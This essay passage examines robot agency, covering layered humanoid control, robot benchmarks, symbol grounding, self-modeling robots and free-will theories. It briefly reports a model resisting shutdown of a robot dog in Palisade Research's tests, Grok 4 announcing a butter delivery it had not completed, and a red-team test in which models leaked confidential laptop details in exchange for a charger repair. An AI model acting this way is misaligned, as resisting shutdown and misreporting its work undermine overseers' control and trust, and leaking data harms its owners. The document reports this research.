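- **System 2** interprets the scene and the instructions, and puts the steps of a task in order. One such step is "Carry the bowls to the counter".
- **System 1** takes in camera images, touch and joint positions, and sets a target for every joint 200 times a second.
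- **System 0** turns these targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced.

System 0 is a small neural network that learned from more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. With all three layers running, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions without human help. These are the company's claims about its own demonstration.

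Other companies divide the work in similar ways. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) has one layer that interprets the scene and another that produces movements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a planner called Gemini Robotics ER 2 and a separate vision-language-action model (VLA) that turns camera images and instructions into movements.

Figure says only that System 2 reasons slowly and gives no rate for it. Suppose a planner makes one decision per second while the robot moves at 1 metre per second. The robot travels a metre between decisions, and over that metre a controller running at 200 hertz makes 200 corrections, one every 5 millimetres.

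Many language models are slower than that. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models from Anthropic and other companies could control robots, mostly in simulation. The researchers estimate that keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without written reasoning. The researchers paused the simulation while a model was computing, so the results for direct control show what the models could do if their speed didn't matter.

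A movement layer can also run for a while without using new information. In *CLIFT* (2026), the movement model for a humanoid plans 1.6 seconds of action and carries out the whole plan before planning again, while a separate controller keeps the robot balanced.

| What is updating | Updates per second | Distance between updates at 1 metre per second |
|---|---|---|
| Language models tested by Berman and colleagues | 0.2–0.4 | 2.5–5 m |
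| Movement model in *CLIFT* | about 0.6 | 1.6 m |
| Planner in the example | 1 | 1 m |
| Controller for a legged robot | about 83 | 1.2 cm |
| Figure's System 1 | 200 | 5 mm |
| Figure's System 0 | 1,000 | 1 mm |

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an incident with almost the same numbers, from a day in August 2025 when two teams of the company's employees programmed robot dogs. One team told its dog to walk forward at 1 metre per second for 5 seconds, without realising that the other team's table was less than 5 metres away. The dog walked straight towards the table until the event's organiser grabbed it and switched it off.

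The organiser was acting as a safety stop outside the software. A robot needs one because any of its layers can be wrong. The stop is often a button that cuts power to the motors. This works well for a robot on wheels, but a humanoid without motor power falls over, possibly onto someone, so it also needs a way to stop while staying balanced. According to Parada, Google's planner can bring a robot to a safe stop if a person comes too close, but the robot still needs an independent stop in case the planner fails to detect the person. The planner also shouldn't have access to the independent stop, because a model controlling a robot dog acted to avoid being switched off in Palisade Research's tests.

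### Which layer does the choosing?

Choice is easiest to rule out in System 0. It can respond to a slipping foot within milliseconds, much as a person's reflexes do, but it follows whatever targets it receives. System 1 is a harder case because it settles details that the planner leaves open, such as how to grip the medicine bottle. By McCarthy's standard, System 1 chooses a grip only if it works out what would happen with different grips.

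The planner is the layer most likely to make the choice between the charger and the bedroom, since no other layer compares the two errands. But its causal control depends on the layers below following its plan, and they may not.

Berman and colleagues paired several language models with MolmoAct, a VLA that controls a robot arm, on simulated kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The VLA proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, adjust or replace it. On tasks from a standard set, every pair did worse than the VLA alone. Performance dropped more with Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in most of the other tests, than with some weaker models, because it overrode good proposals too often.

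The researchers then added three tasks that the VLA could never complete by itself. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 followed its proposals much less often than before. Two older models, Opus 4 and 4.1, followed them about as often as when the proposals were good. These older models made the final decision on every movement, but apparently weren't judging the proposals at all. Only Mythos Preview solved a significant share of the new tasks. The newer Opus models were better at noticing a bad proposal than at finding a good one.

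Supervision has since produced better results with other models. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested the model that OpenAI released in September 2026. When Astra reviewed and refined a VLA's proposed movements before the robot made them, the pair did substantially better than either model alone. Frequent review was expensive, but reviewing longer sequences at a time gave better value.

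The whole robot acts, not only its planner, because only the whole machine can carry medicine to a bedroom. Similarly, a person who decides to cross a room doesn't choose the tension in each calf muscle, but we still say that she crossed the room, not just a part of her brain. The delivery robot's planner does compare the plans, so an experimenter who wants to know why the robot turned back should start there.

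What a language model "can" do with a robot also depends on where one draws the boundary, as McCarthy said about people. The models in Berman's study completed between 0 and 5.5 percent of the kitchen tasks when they directed a simulated arm's movements directly, and none of them got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. The same models could steer a four-legged robot through simple environments when they were given a ready-made program for walking. Berman and colleagues conclude that testing a model by itself will understate what it can do as part of a robot.

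The way the layers communicate affects how easily researchers can test causal control. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planner that uses a VLA or a navigation program as a tool. An experimenter could intercept a call such as "go to the charger", replace it with "go to the bedroom", and see what the robot does. Figure's System 2 passes its goals to System 1 as lists of numbers that a person can't read directly, so an experimenter would first have to find out which numbers stand for the charger.

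### Predicting what an action will do

A VLA may go straight from a camera image to a movement without computing what the movement will lead to. Some newer systems, called world action models, first generate a video of how the next few moments should look, then work out which movements would produce it. In outline, the two methods are

imagine first: future = F(images, instruction), then action = A(images, future)

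act directly: action = D(images, instruction)

Generating a video of the future before moving slows a robot down. *Fast-WAM* (2026) tests whether this step is necessary. Its model learns to predict video during training but skips the prediction when it controls a robot. It remained competitive with versions that generated the video first, while removing video prediction from training hurt performance much more. The paper suggests that predicting video may help mainly because it teaches the model how the physical world behaves.

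This seemed to show that robots didn't need forecasts when acting. But *iWAM* (November 2026) found that Fast-WAM's method kept up only on familiar tasks, and fell well behind in tasks and environments that weren't in its training. As with McCarthy's two tic-tac-toe programs, the difference doesn't show in familiar situations but can in new ones, where a stored answer may no longer fit.

*iWAM* proposes a compromise in which a learned model extracts, in a single step, the information about the future that the robot needs, without producing the full video. A forecast may still guide the robot, even though nobody can watch that forecast as a video.

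Even a robot that generates a full video may not be choosing between futures, because the video may show only one, in which the robot does what it was told. At present, robots that compare the results of two plans, as the delivery robot does, mostly do so with the planner.

Google has started to test its planner on related abilities. According to Parada, the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark measures whether a planner can predict if a task is possible, refuse to make an unsafe call to a VLA, and ask a person for help when it is uncertain. A planner also has to keep track of its progress. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 put video frames into the correct one of five bands of progress, such as 40 to 60 percent complete, 57.4 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. It did better at finding the moment when something happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee.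 Its accuracy was 91.3 percent and its average error was 0.96 seconds, which is long enough to overfill a cup if the coffee is poured fast.

Engineers also use predicted video to test robots before letting them move. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) did this with Veo, Google's video-generating model, in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. Here the engineers, rather than the robot, learn what the robot would do. If they then adjust the robot, its behaviour reflects their forecast, just as a robot vacuum's battery threshold reflects its designers' forecast.

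Astra provides a small but fairly clear example of a model acting for a later result. On real robots, it moved the camera to get a view it needed for its next actions. Moving the camera helped with the task only by making a later step possible. But Astra could also lose track of changes it had made and, for example, leave a refrigerator open while it worked on the next step.

### Butter-Bench

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested several language models on household errands. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, connected the models to a small wheeled robot with a camera, a map and a tray but no arms. The model could drive and turn the robot, take photos, send messages and return the robot to its dock. Because there were no arms to control, the robot didn't need a vision-language-action model (VLA), and a failure was more likely to come from the language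 model.

Six models attempted six errands five times each. Three people also did the errands, using the same tools through a web page. They had not seen the building or been told the errands in advance. The table combines the runs of all six models.

| Errand | Successful runs by models, out of 30 | Success rate for people |
|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 19 | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 13 | 100% |
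| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask or search | 0 | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 3 | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in moves of at most 4 metres | 6 | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 8 | 100% |

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40 percent of its runs, while people averaged 95 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 37 percent, only one run fewer out of 30, so the ranking of the leading models means little. Gemini Robotics ER 1.5, which Google trained for robots, scored 27 percent.

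The errand that required waiting resembles the delivery robot's job. In one run, Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter and went back to its dock six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. A robot delivering medicine this way would leave with the dose still on board. Such a robot may have a goal in List's sense, but the goal seems closer to "reach the marked spot" than to "get the butter to the person who wants it".

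A model's success or failure did not always reflect how well it reasoned. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's three successes at reaching the kitchen to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line through the walls, and after enough failed attempts the robot could drift around the corner. But in one run, Claude failed to identify the butter because it got lost while moving in for a closer look at the right bag. The researchers point out that gathering more information is often better than making a confident guess.

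During early development, the robot's charging dock broke while its battery was running down, and the software kept telling Claude Sonnet 3.5 to dock. In its first two replies, the model recommended that someone check the dock. Later it wrote that it had become conscious, diagnosed itself with "docking anxiety" and composed a musical about its situation. Some of this probably came from stories about robots, since in one passage the model repeated the computer's famous refusal from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce the episode in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt.

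They then tried to exploit a low battery by leading models to believe that the charger was broken and offering to fix it if the robot shared confidential information from a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, perhaps without understanding that it was confidential. GPT-5 refused to share what was on the screen but revealed where the open laptop was. These replies don't show that either model was trying to save itself. To test that, one would have to make the same requests with a full battery and see whether the models refused more often.

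The results are from October 2025, and the models tested are now old. The 2026 tests of Astra covered other tasks and let the model study successful demonstrations beforehand and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. Under these conditions, it almost always succeeded on some sets of simulated tasks. The demonstrations helped much less with tasks that differed from them, and such tasks are common in a home.

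### Project Fetch

For an experiment on programming robots, Anthropic randomly assigned eight employees, none of them robotics experts, to two teams. Each team had to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program of their own, and finally with no person steering it. Only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of the eight tasks, while the other completed six, and it took about half as long on the tasks that both completed. Neither team got its dog to fetch the ball by itself. With only two teams, the result might partly reflect who was on them. The team without Claude had also lost a tool that its members used every day.

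In 2026 Anthropic repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that a researcher only plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, and approved each command and each new task. The table covers the four tasks that both human teams had completed, and the model's time is an average over three trials.

| Who did the programming | Time for the four tasks |
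|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
| People with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Opus 4.7 still couldn't get the robot dog to fetch the ball. It moved the dog into position behind the ball but had poor control when trying to knock the ball back. People using a hand controller learned to do this with practice, because they could see the ball going off course and correct the next push. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably succeed with more time and better supporting software, since a colleague with more robotics experience had written a working program.

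Programming a robot is different from controlling it while it moves. When Claude writes a program for the robot dog to follow, the program's rules contain Claude's forecasts about what will happen, and those forecasts may stay fixed while the dog moves. In 2025, the team with Claude trained its program to look for green balls because its ball was green. The dog had trouble finding the ball when somebody put it on artificial grass, which was also green.

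If the language model stays in charge during the run, it can respond to surprises, but it has to keep track of where it is and what it has done. Berman and colleagues asked models to steer a real robot dog once around an office corridor using only its camera. All of them failed, often because they missed a turn or thought they had already taken it. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, the researchers deleted most of the record of earlier steps, keeping only the first ten turns and the latest six or twelve. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse. This suggests that the models mostly reacted to recent events and made little use of earlier ones. A robot that has to resume a delivery after an hour's charging would need a more reliable memory.

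### What a body changes

A software agent can often try again after a mistake. If it breaks a file, for example, it can usually restore a copy. Not all of its mistakes can be undone, and deleting the blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh wouldn't have erased it from readers' memories. But a robot can do irreversible damage even in ordinary tasks, such as by dropping a glass bottle of medicine, and Astra couldn't reliably recover from such mistakes.

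Astra's results show how much a model can depend on second attempts. Allowing it up to ten times as many steps roughly tripled its success rate on RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks that often require precise use of two arms. On real robots, it was harder to improve success by allowing more time, because of safety constraints, mechanical limits and the need to act promptly. Each failed grasp also uses some of the battery and slightly wears the motors and gears, so deciding whether to try again affects what the robot will be able to do later.

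Because its battery is limited, the delivery robot has to choose between charging first and taking the medicine straight to the bedroom. A language model on a server also uses electricity, but it rarely has to plan around it. The robot's body can also be in only one place at a time, so going to the charger means staying away from the patient. A software agent may be able to start a second copy and do two jobs at once.

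Delay affects a robot differently from a chess program, because the robot's surroundings can change while it reasons. In a test built for real-time conditions, Astra's observations could go out of date while it was reasoning about them. A robot may decide to go through a door that was open when it took a picture, then find it shut on arrival. Longer reasoning can improve a plan but leave it based on older information, so the robot also has to choose when to stop reasoning.

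A robot can also endanger people who didn't give it the instruction. In Berman's tests on a real robot dog, Grok 4.1 Fast made the dog charge at its target's reflection in a glass door until somebody stopped it. In another run, Opus 4.6 recognised a small bin, judged that it was out of the way and walked the dog into it. The dog's leg got caught, and it dragged the bin for a couple of metres. A passer-by would have been in danger in either case, even though the instruction was harmless and the model was trying to follow it.

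A language model can make such mistakes when it lacks information about the robot's body. Sharrock and colleagues' robot tried to drive down stairs before they told their models that it had wheels. After that, the models avoided stairs, though one robot still fell off the edge when its model moved it closer to photograph the stairs for a warning. The researchers note that nobody can list every physical limit in advance, which is one reason some engineers build robots that learn models of their own bodies.

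### One planner, many robots

Google offers Gemini Robotics ER 2 online to developers with different kinds of robots. It has directed a humanoid, a pair of robot arms working together on a task, and Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, told The Next Web that the goal was an "intelligence layer that can be used by every robot" (*Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*).

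If the delivery robot uses a planner like this, some of the limits of its body don't apply to the planner. The robot can be in only one corridor, but the same model may also be directing an arm in a factory at that moment. If the robot falls down the stairs or its battery runs out, the model keeps running on its server and stays available to its other users. When the planner writes "my battery is low", "my" is accurate for the robot it is controlling but not for the computer that produced the sentence.

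The robot's experiences also don't automatically change the planner. In the simulated tests of Astra, each episode started with the same weights and the same prepared notes, so nothing the planner learned from a failure carried over to the next. If the developer retrained the model on one robot's records, the new version might go to every robot. Having a body doesn't give the planner any more control over its training, copying or retirement than it had as a chatbot.

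The planner can also run on the robot itself, and Figure says that its robots handle perception, movement and reasoning on board. Such a robot can keep going when the internet connection fails, while one that depends on a distant planner would have to stop or carry on with its last instruction. If it carried on at 1 metre per second, it would travel three metres during a three-second interruption. An on-board planner stops when the battery is flat, but its weights are a file that the company can copy into another robot, so losing one robot need not mean losing the model. Anything stored only on that robot, such as the note about the undelivered medicine, would be lost.

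## Whether a body gives a system a self and needs of its own

Many researchers think a robot's body is much more than a replaceable part, even though a company can copy the robot's planner into another machine. In their view, the body supplies things that a text-only system lacks. A robot that handles medicine bottles might mean something by "bottle". It has to tell its own arm from the rest of the room, and it can break or run out of power. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because a robot could have an excellent model of its arm without anything mattering to it.

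### Connecting words to things

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. A person who already speaks another language might eventually decipher it, as scholars have done with ancient scripts, but it would be hopeless as a way to learn a first language. Harnad adds in a footnote that having all of Chinese literature wouldn't help. A model trained only on text is in a similar situation.

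Harnad's solution starts with the senses. A learner stores impressions of horses, picks out the features that separate horses from donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to those features. If she does the same for "stripes", she can recognise her first zebra from the description "a horse with stripes". Harnad thought neural networks could find the features. But he rejected plugging a camera into a finished symbol system, because he thought symbols had to get their meaning "from the ground up".

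If its developers trained it mostly on text and connected it to a camera later, the delivery robot's planner looks much like the arrangement he rejected, though a model that also learns from captioned pictures does learn which visual features go with "bottle". Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, still holds that language models lack direct grounding and depend on the grounding of the people who wrote the text. He favours a harder version of the Turing test, in which a machine must match people at dealing with physical things as well as at conversation. The models in Butter-Bench were far from passing such a test. But on his 1990 account a learner grounds words one at a time, so a robot that reliably picks out medicine bottles could have a grounded use of "bottle" long before it passed. Passing wouldn't show that the robot felt anything when it understood a sentence, which Harnad treats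 as a separate question.

According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for words to refer to things. A camera turns a bottle into numbers, so linking the word "bottle" to those numbers only links one representation to another. The paper gives the example of brain implants that record everything millions of people sense and do from birth, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The model would connect words, sights and movements in great detail without ever interacting with a bottle.

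The paper instead combines two accounts of representation that Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss, one based on the information a state carries and the other on the function it acquired through learning. The information can come through other people, which is how most of us can think about enriched uranium. The state must be able to fail at its function because of how the world is. On this view, training that rewards a chatbot for truthful answers would be enough to give its states such a function.

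By this standard, a robot's body may contribute nothing. In SayCan, a 2022 robot project, a language model broke requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for other software to carry out. The model's training never depended on whether the robot got the apple, so the paper concludes that the body did nothing to ground the model's words. It contrasts SayCan with an agent in a virtual world that looked at an unfamiliar object, received the text "This is a dax", and later earned a reward for picking up the dax when told to.

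The paper may overrate chatbots. Human graders reward statements they believe, so training could give a model the job of agreeing with graders, even when they are wrong. Physical results, such as whether current flows when the delivery robot docks, don't depend on what anyone believes. This seems the best reason to expect a body to help with meaning, but it applies only if those results change what the model learns.

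*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that any grounding a language model has comes from people, and that the model can only lose some of it, by hallucinating. It distinguishes physical contact with the world, reliable information about it, and membership in a community whose members give one another reasons. Sensors and motors could help a robot with contact and information, but they don't make it a member of such a community.

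Some evidence suggests that models learn more than which words appear together. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) describes a test that used one token for a thing in the surroundings and an unrelated token for its name, so that the model couldn't match them by spelling. The model gave the name a higher probability when the matching thing was present, and co-occurrence alone didn't fully explain the increase. But both ends of that link are still tokens, so the objection about linking one representation to another also applies here.

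A working robot's language may also affect its behaviour less than it seems to. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, audited 105 papers on robots and virtual agents that use language. In 97 of them, researchers altered the language-based part of the system and reported an effect on behaviour, and in 76 they checked its content against the agent's surroundings. Only 30 showed that the result of an action led to a revision that changed what the agent did next. This last kind of evidence would be especially useful for the delivery robot. If the robot writes that the bottle is on the table, then reaches out and finds nothing there, its next move should change.

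The layer that moves the arm may also lose distinctions in the planner's wording. According to *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026), many vision-language-action models use language mainly to specify a goal, and their designers haven't explicitly matched action representations to the differences between verbs. For example, "put down" and "drop" can both leave a bottle on the table, but dropping a glass bottle could break it.

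### Learning the shape of its own body

Tony Prescott, a roboticist who tries to build a sense of self in robots, argues in an Aeon essay that the human self rests on the difference between what is and isn't part of one's body. He starts with what philosophers call the minimal self, a sense of owning one's body and causing one's actions, without any awareness of lasting through time. Parts of this sense can break down. Some people with brain damage don't regard one of their hands as their own, and some people with schizophrenia experience their actions as controlled by someone else.

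Other vertebrates probably have a minimal self too, because it stops a hungry animal from eating itself. An electric fish can tell whether a small disturbance in the electric field around it came from its own tail or from prey. A robot similarly has to tell its own arm from other objects when the arm passes in front of its camera.

*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, 2006) described a robot that worked out its own structure. It had four legs and eight motors, but no information about how its parts fitted together. It made a movement, recorded its sensor readings, and generated several models of its body that could explain them. It then chose a movement for which the models predicted different readings, because the result would help rule some of them out. After 16 movements, it used the best model to search for a way to walk. When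 the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a different gait.

Lipson's group later used neural networks to learn such models. Kwiatkowski and Lipson (2019), in *Task-Agnostic Self-Modeling Machines*, trained one on a robot arm's random movements. Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, surrounded an arm with cameras. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2025), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, needed only video from one camera.

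| Robot | What its self-model predicted | How well it did |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, 2006 | What its sensors would report when it moved its legs | Good enough to find a new gait after the damage |
| Arm, 2019 | Where its hand would end up | Within about 4 cm, after less than 35 hours of training |
| Arm, 2022 | Which points in space its body would fill | Within about 1 percent of its workspace |
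| Arm, 2025 | Its shape and movement, learned from ordinary video | Good enough to plan movements and adapt to damage |

A 4-centimetre error is large for a hand that has to pick things up. The 2019 arm completed all its pick-and-place trials when it could correct its position along the way, but only 44 percent when it relied on the self-model alone.

These robots have control over outcomes because they choose movements based on their predicted results. It is less clear whether they have even a minimal self. The same method could learn the shape of a crane that the robot operated by remote control, and the resulting model would not distinguish the crane from the robot's own body. An experimenter could push the arm to test whether the robot can tell the push from its own movement, as the electric fish tells prey from its tail. The models also represent only the robot's limbs, not its decisions,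 such as whether to resume a delivery.

Prescott concludes that an AI without a body could never have a sense of self like ours, but that a robot might. Children develop a bodily self years before they start telling stories about who they are. A language model has learned from a huge number of those stories but has no body. Using it to plan a robot's actions doesn't provide the missing bodily self unless it can use the robot's model of its own body. If many robots share the same planner, it has no single body to learn about.

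He also quotes Dennett's description of a minimal self as an organisation that tends to "distinguish, control and preserve" parts of the world. Lipson's robots distinguish and control to some extent, but preserve much less. The 2006 machine looked for a new gait because its designers had given it the goal of moving forward, and it had no goal of protecting its remaining legs.

### Tani's robots and the dark room

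Jun Tani, a roboticist at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, compared purely reactive robots to steel balls in a pinball machine. White and Tani (2017), in *From Biological to Synthetic Neurorobotics Approaches*, argue that such robots lack subjectivity, a point of view of their own from which to direct their actions. In their account, a robot would develop this point of view gradually by moving around and learning what to expect from its own position, and its self would become noticeable when those expectations fail.

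Namikawa, Nishimoto and Tani (2011), in *A Neurodynamic Account of Spontaneous Behavior*, tested how a robot might vary its actions without a random draw. A humanoid learned to move an object around by imitating demonstrations that switched between actions at random. Its neural network predicted what the robot would sense next. After training, the parts of the network that changed quickly produced the individual movements, and the parts that changed slowly put them in order. The robot varied the order in line with the probabilities in the demonstrations, although the network followed fixed equations. The variation came from chaos in the slow parts, where tiny differences grew until they changed which action came next. This worked only when the researchers had set the two speeds suitably.

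The experiment is a physical version of List's toy case. The network is deterministic, but a description of what the robot has just done leaves its next action open. The variation also comes from what the robot has learned, whereas a language model needs a separate random draw. But Keshet's objection that randomness isn't authorship also applies to chaos. The robot had no reason to prefer one position for the object over another, and nothing depended on where the object went.

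Prediction alone doesn't supply such a reason. White and Tani discuss the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that brains work to minimise surprise. The theory raises the question of why an animal doesn't just stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. One obvious answer is that the animal would get hungry, whereas a robot could sit on its charging dock for years.

### Farnsworth's six conditions

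Keith Farnsworth, a biologist at Queen's University Belfast, thinks present robots lack free will mainly because they lack a self, which in his sense requires more than a model of one's body. *Can a Robot Have Free Will?* (Farnsworth, 2017) sets six conditions for free will, which the delivery robot only partly meets.

| Condition | The delivery robot |
|---|---|
| 1. There is a self, which requires organisational closure | No, because people made its parts and wrote its software |
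| 2. More than one option has a real chance of happening | Yes, if List is right about levels of description |
| 3. Something internal, and not merely chance, selects the option | Yes, when its comparison of the two plans settles the matter |
| 4. Options come from a self-model that predicts their results | Partly, since it forecasts its battery better than its own later decisions |
| 5. It judges the options by an internally generated goal | No, because its makers and owner supplied the goal |
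| 6. It has at least two nested levels of choice and goal, for "deep" free will | It has something like two levels, but Farnsworth would not count them |

A system has organisational closure if it makes its own parts. In a simple chemical example, molecule A speeds up the reaction that makes B, B speeds up the reaction that makes A, and both form from "food" molecules in the surroundings. A living cell does this on a vast scale. A Mars rover doesn't make its own parts, so Farnsworth regards it as an extension of the people who built it, like a very sophisticated hammer. He says that the rover and its design team together seem to pass the test, much as Kenton's thermostat and its designers did.

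The fifth condition demands more than purposeful behaviour. Farnsworth has a separate test for purpose, which looks at how well a system functions (*F*) after an action *a*, and compares this with a random action *r*. In simplified form:

I(a; F) > 0, and F after a > F after r

The action must carry information about how well the system will function later, and the system must do better than it would by acting at random. A robot that recharges when its battery falls to 12 percent meets both conditions. But the robot's makers decided what counts as functioning well, so in Farnsworth's view the goal behind the action isn't the robot's own.

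Farnsworth illustrates the sixth condition with a bacterium that swims towards glucose. It has one level of goal, because it seeks a higher concentration but can't change the internal settings that control its search. If it could adjust those settings by a plan of its own, it would have two. The delivery robot does something similar when it sets itself a threshold of 40 percent for resuming its errand, because the threshold serves a further goal. But he counts only levels that belong to a closed whole, so the robot scores zero.

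The argument therefore depends almost entirely on closure, since Farnsworth agrees that computing power isn't the obstacle. He needs closure to answer the philosopher Galen Strawson, who argued that nobody can have free will without being the cause of themselves. A cell at least builds itself, though it starts with genes and materials from its parent.

Closure would also count against the free will of the patient in the bedroom if she had a pacemaker, because other people designed and made it and she would die without it. Yet few people would think that it made her choices any less free. Farnsworth could allow a few manufactured parts, but he would then have to say how many a free agent may have.

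### Are only organisms agents?

The physiologists Raymond and Denis Noble also restrict agency to living things, but on different grounds. In *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent* (Noble and Noble, 2025), they argue that organisms use chance. When the immune system meets an unfamiliar invader, it greatly increases the mutation rate in a small stretch of the DNA that codes for antibodies. Most of the results are useless, but one may fit the invader well enough to neutralise it. The Nobles speculate that organisms make choices in a similar way, with noise in the nervous system generating options and the organism picking one that fits the problem well enough. Such a choice could be both unpredictable and reasonable.

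A language-model agent that samples five plans and keeps the best seems to use chance much as organisms do. The Nobles wouldn't accept this comparison, because programmers put the randomness in the agent, while organisms use chance at every level from molecules to social life. In their example, Jack goes up the hill partly to fetch water and partly to be with Jill, and each is guessing what the other will do.

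The Nobles' point about programmers is weak, because evolution built mutation into the immune system without any organism choosing it. People do differ from software in having many levels, but the Nobles don't show why one level isn't enough if it already produces new options and selects among them. List's soft-drink example also counts against their claim that an entirely predictable AI would only be a tool.

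The Nobles think a machine that reproduced the whole process would erase the distinction between living and artificial. The claim that "only organisms are agents" therefore excludes only the machines that exist now, and it rests on a theory of choice that is partly speculation.

### Is the need to recharge the robot's own?

In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that can be harmed and that regulate their own condition, as animals regulate their temperature and blood sugar. Soft materials full of sensors would make the robots vulnerable and let them detect damage early. Man and Damasio hoped that objects would then matter to a robot according to whether they helped or harmed it, and that this could be the start of something like feelings.

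Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven (2022) tested a small part of the idea in software, in *Need Is All You Need*. Their program classified pictures, such as handwritten digits, and what it took in could raise or lower its learning rate. A mistake could therefore leave it less able to learn. They then kept changing which labels went with which pictures. The vulnerable program adapted better than an ordinary one, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. So vulnerability can help a learner, though the result is no reason to think the program felt anything.

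The delivery robot needs to recharge, as a phone does, because both need power to do a job that people want done. If the robot's battery goes flat, plugging it in restores nearly everything, but a starving person's body breaks down its own tissues, and food that arrives too late won't save her.

But being able to recover can't be the whole difference, because a tardigrade, a tiny animal often found in moss, can dry out, almost stop functioning and revive years later when it gets wet, and it still has needs. The tardigrade differs from the robot because its feeding and repair maintain the same body that does the feeding and repairing. The robot recharges to keep making deliveries, but its wheels and stored model would stay in good condition on a shelf for a long time without the robot doing anything.

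Functionalists can argue that the need may be the robot's own even though engineers programmed it, because people's needs also came from outside them, much as Ernie's case suggested about values. People get hungry because ancestors who felt hunger and ate left more offspring. Farnsworth concedes much of this when he says that chance, selection or design must supply any agent's highest goal, including a human's.

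A critic can drop the argument about origins and insist on self-maintenance instead. The functionalist can then describe a robot whose planner gets worse as its battery runs down and its circuits overheat, and which has to find and fit its own spare parts. If it also made those parts from raw materials, it would come close to meeting Farnsworth's first condition. Such a robot would be extremely hard to build, but it would have the organisation the critic asked for. Someone who still denied that it had needs would have to say what else was missing, and would probably say that the robot wouldn't feel anything when its battery was low. That may be true, but it is a claim about consciousness, and bacteria maintain themselves whether or not they feel anything.

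An ordinary delivery robot is far from having needs of its own. It detects a low battery and plans around it, but has very little at stake. Its owner may be glad, because a robot with its own needs would have a reason to recharge first even when it had an urgent dose of medicine to deliver.

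## Surveys of whether people credit robots with free will

A robot might have free will even if it feels nothing. Several researchers have asked whether ordinary people connect feeling with free will. They usually have participants read a short invented story about a machine, change one detail for some of them, and compare the answers. Most people are reluctant to credit a machine with free will, but slightly less so if they think it has feelings.

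### Robots that feel and robots that only seem to

In a 2015 experiment by the philosopher Joshua Shepherd, participants read about a humanoid robot called Sal that finds a wallet and either steals it or returns it. Some were told that robots like Sal feel pain, have emotions, see colours and "consciously deliberate about what to do". Others were told that they do none of these things. According to *When Do Robots Have Free Will?* by Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, participants tended to judge Sal free and responsible when it was described as conscious, and tended not to when it wasn't.

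The wording makes this hard to interpret, because a robot that doesn't "consciously deliberate" may sound like one that doesn't deliberate at all. The dictionary definitions of "conscious" that Sytsma and Snater collected in *Supplemental Materials for “Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will”* include "deliberate; intentional". Some participants may therefore have meant only that the second Sal didn't act on purpose.

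Nahmias and his colleagues left deliberation out of their descriptions. In their first study, 324 students at Georgia State University read about either people or future robots that could be told apart from people only with something like an X-ray. In both versions, one character yelled after getting a hand slammed in a car door, and another stood in a shop for a minute deciding between two cereals. The students then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Eight of the statements measured free will, for example that the robots can make choices, that they can do otherwise, and that what they do is up to them.

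The students attributed much less free will to the robots than to the people, although both behaved in the same way. The robots' average ratings were near the middle of the scale, which suggests that many students weren't sure what to say. Ratings didn't measurably differ between robots that had learned from experience and robots whose knowledge was all programmed in. This is surprising, given how much philosophers argue about engineers who install an agent's values. But Nahmias and colleagues suggest that people may think of every robot as fully programmed, and that a few sentences about learning aren't enough to change their minds.

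Students who thought the robots had conscious experiences also rated them as having more free will. Some of these students may have given high ratings on every question, so a second study gave 278 students randomly assigned descriptions of the robots. Some read that the robots "actually feel pain, see colors, and experience emotions", and others read that the robots only appear to.

| What the students rated | How much higher the rating was for conscious robots |
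|---|---|
| Sensations, such as hearing the sounds in music | 0.91 points |
| Basic emotions, such as fear | 0.59 points |
| Social emotions, such as guilt and pride | 0.40 points |
| Free will | 0.31 points |
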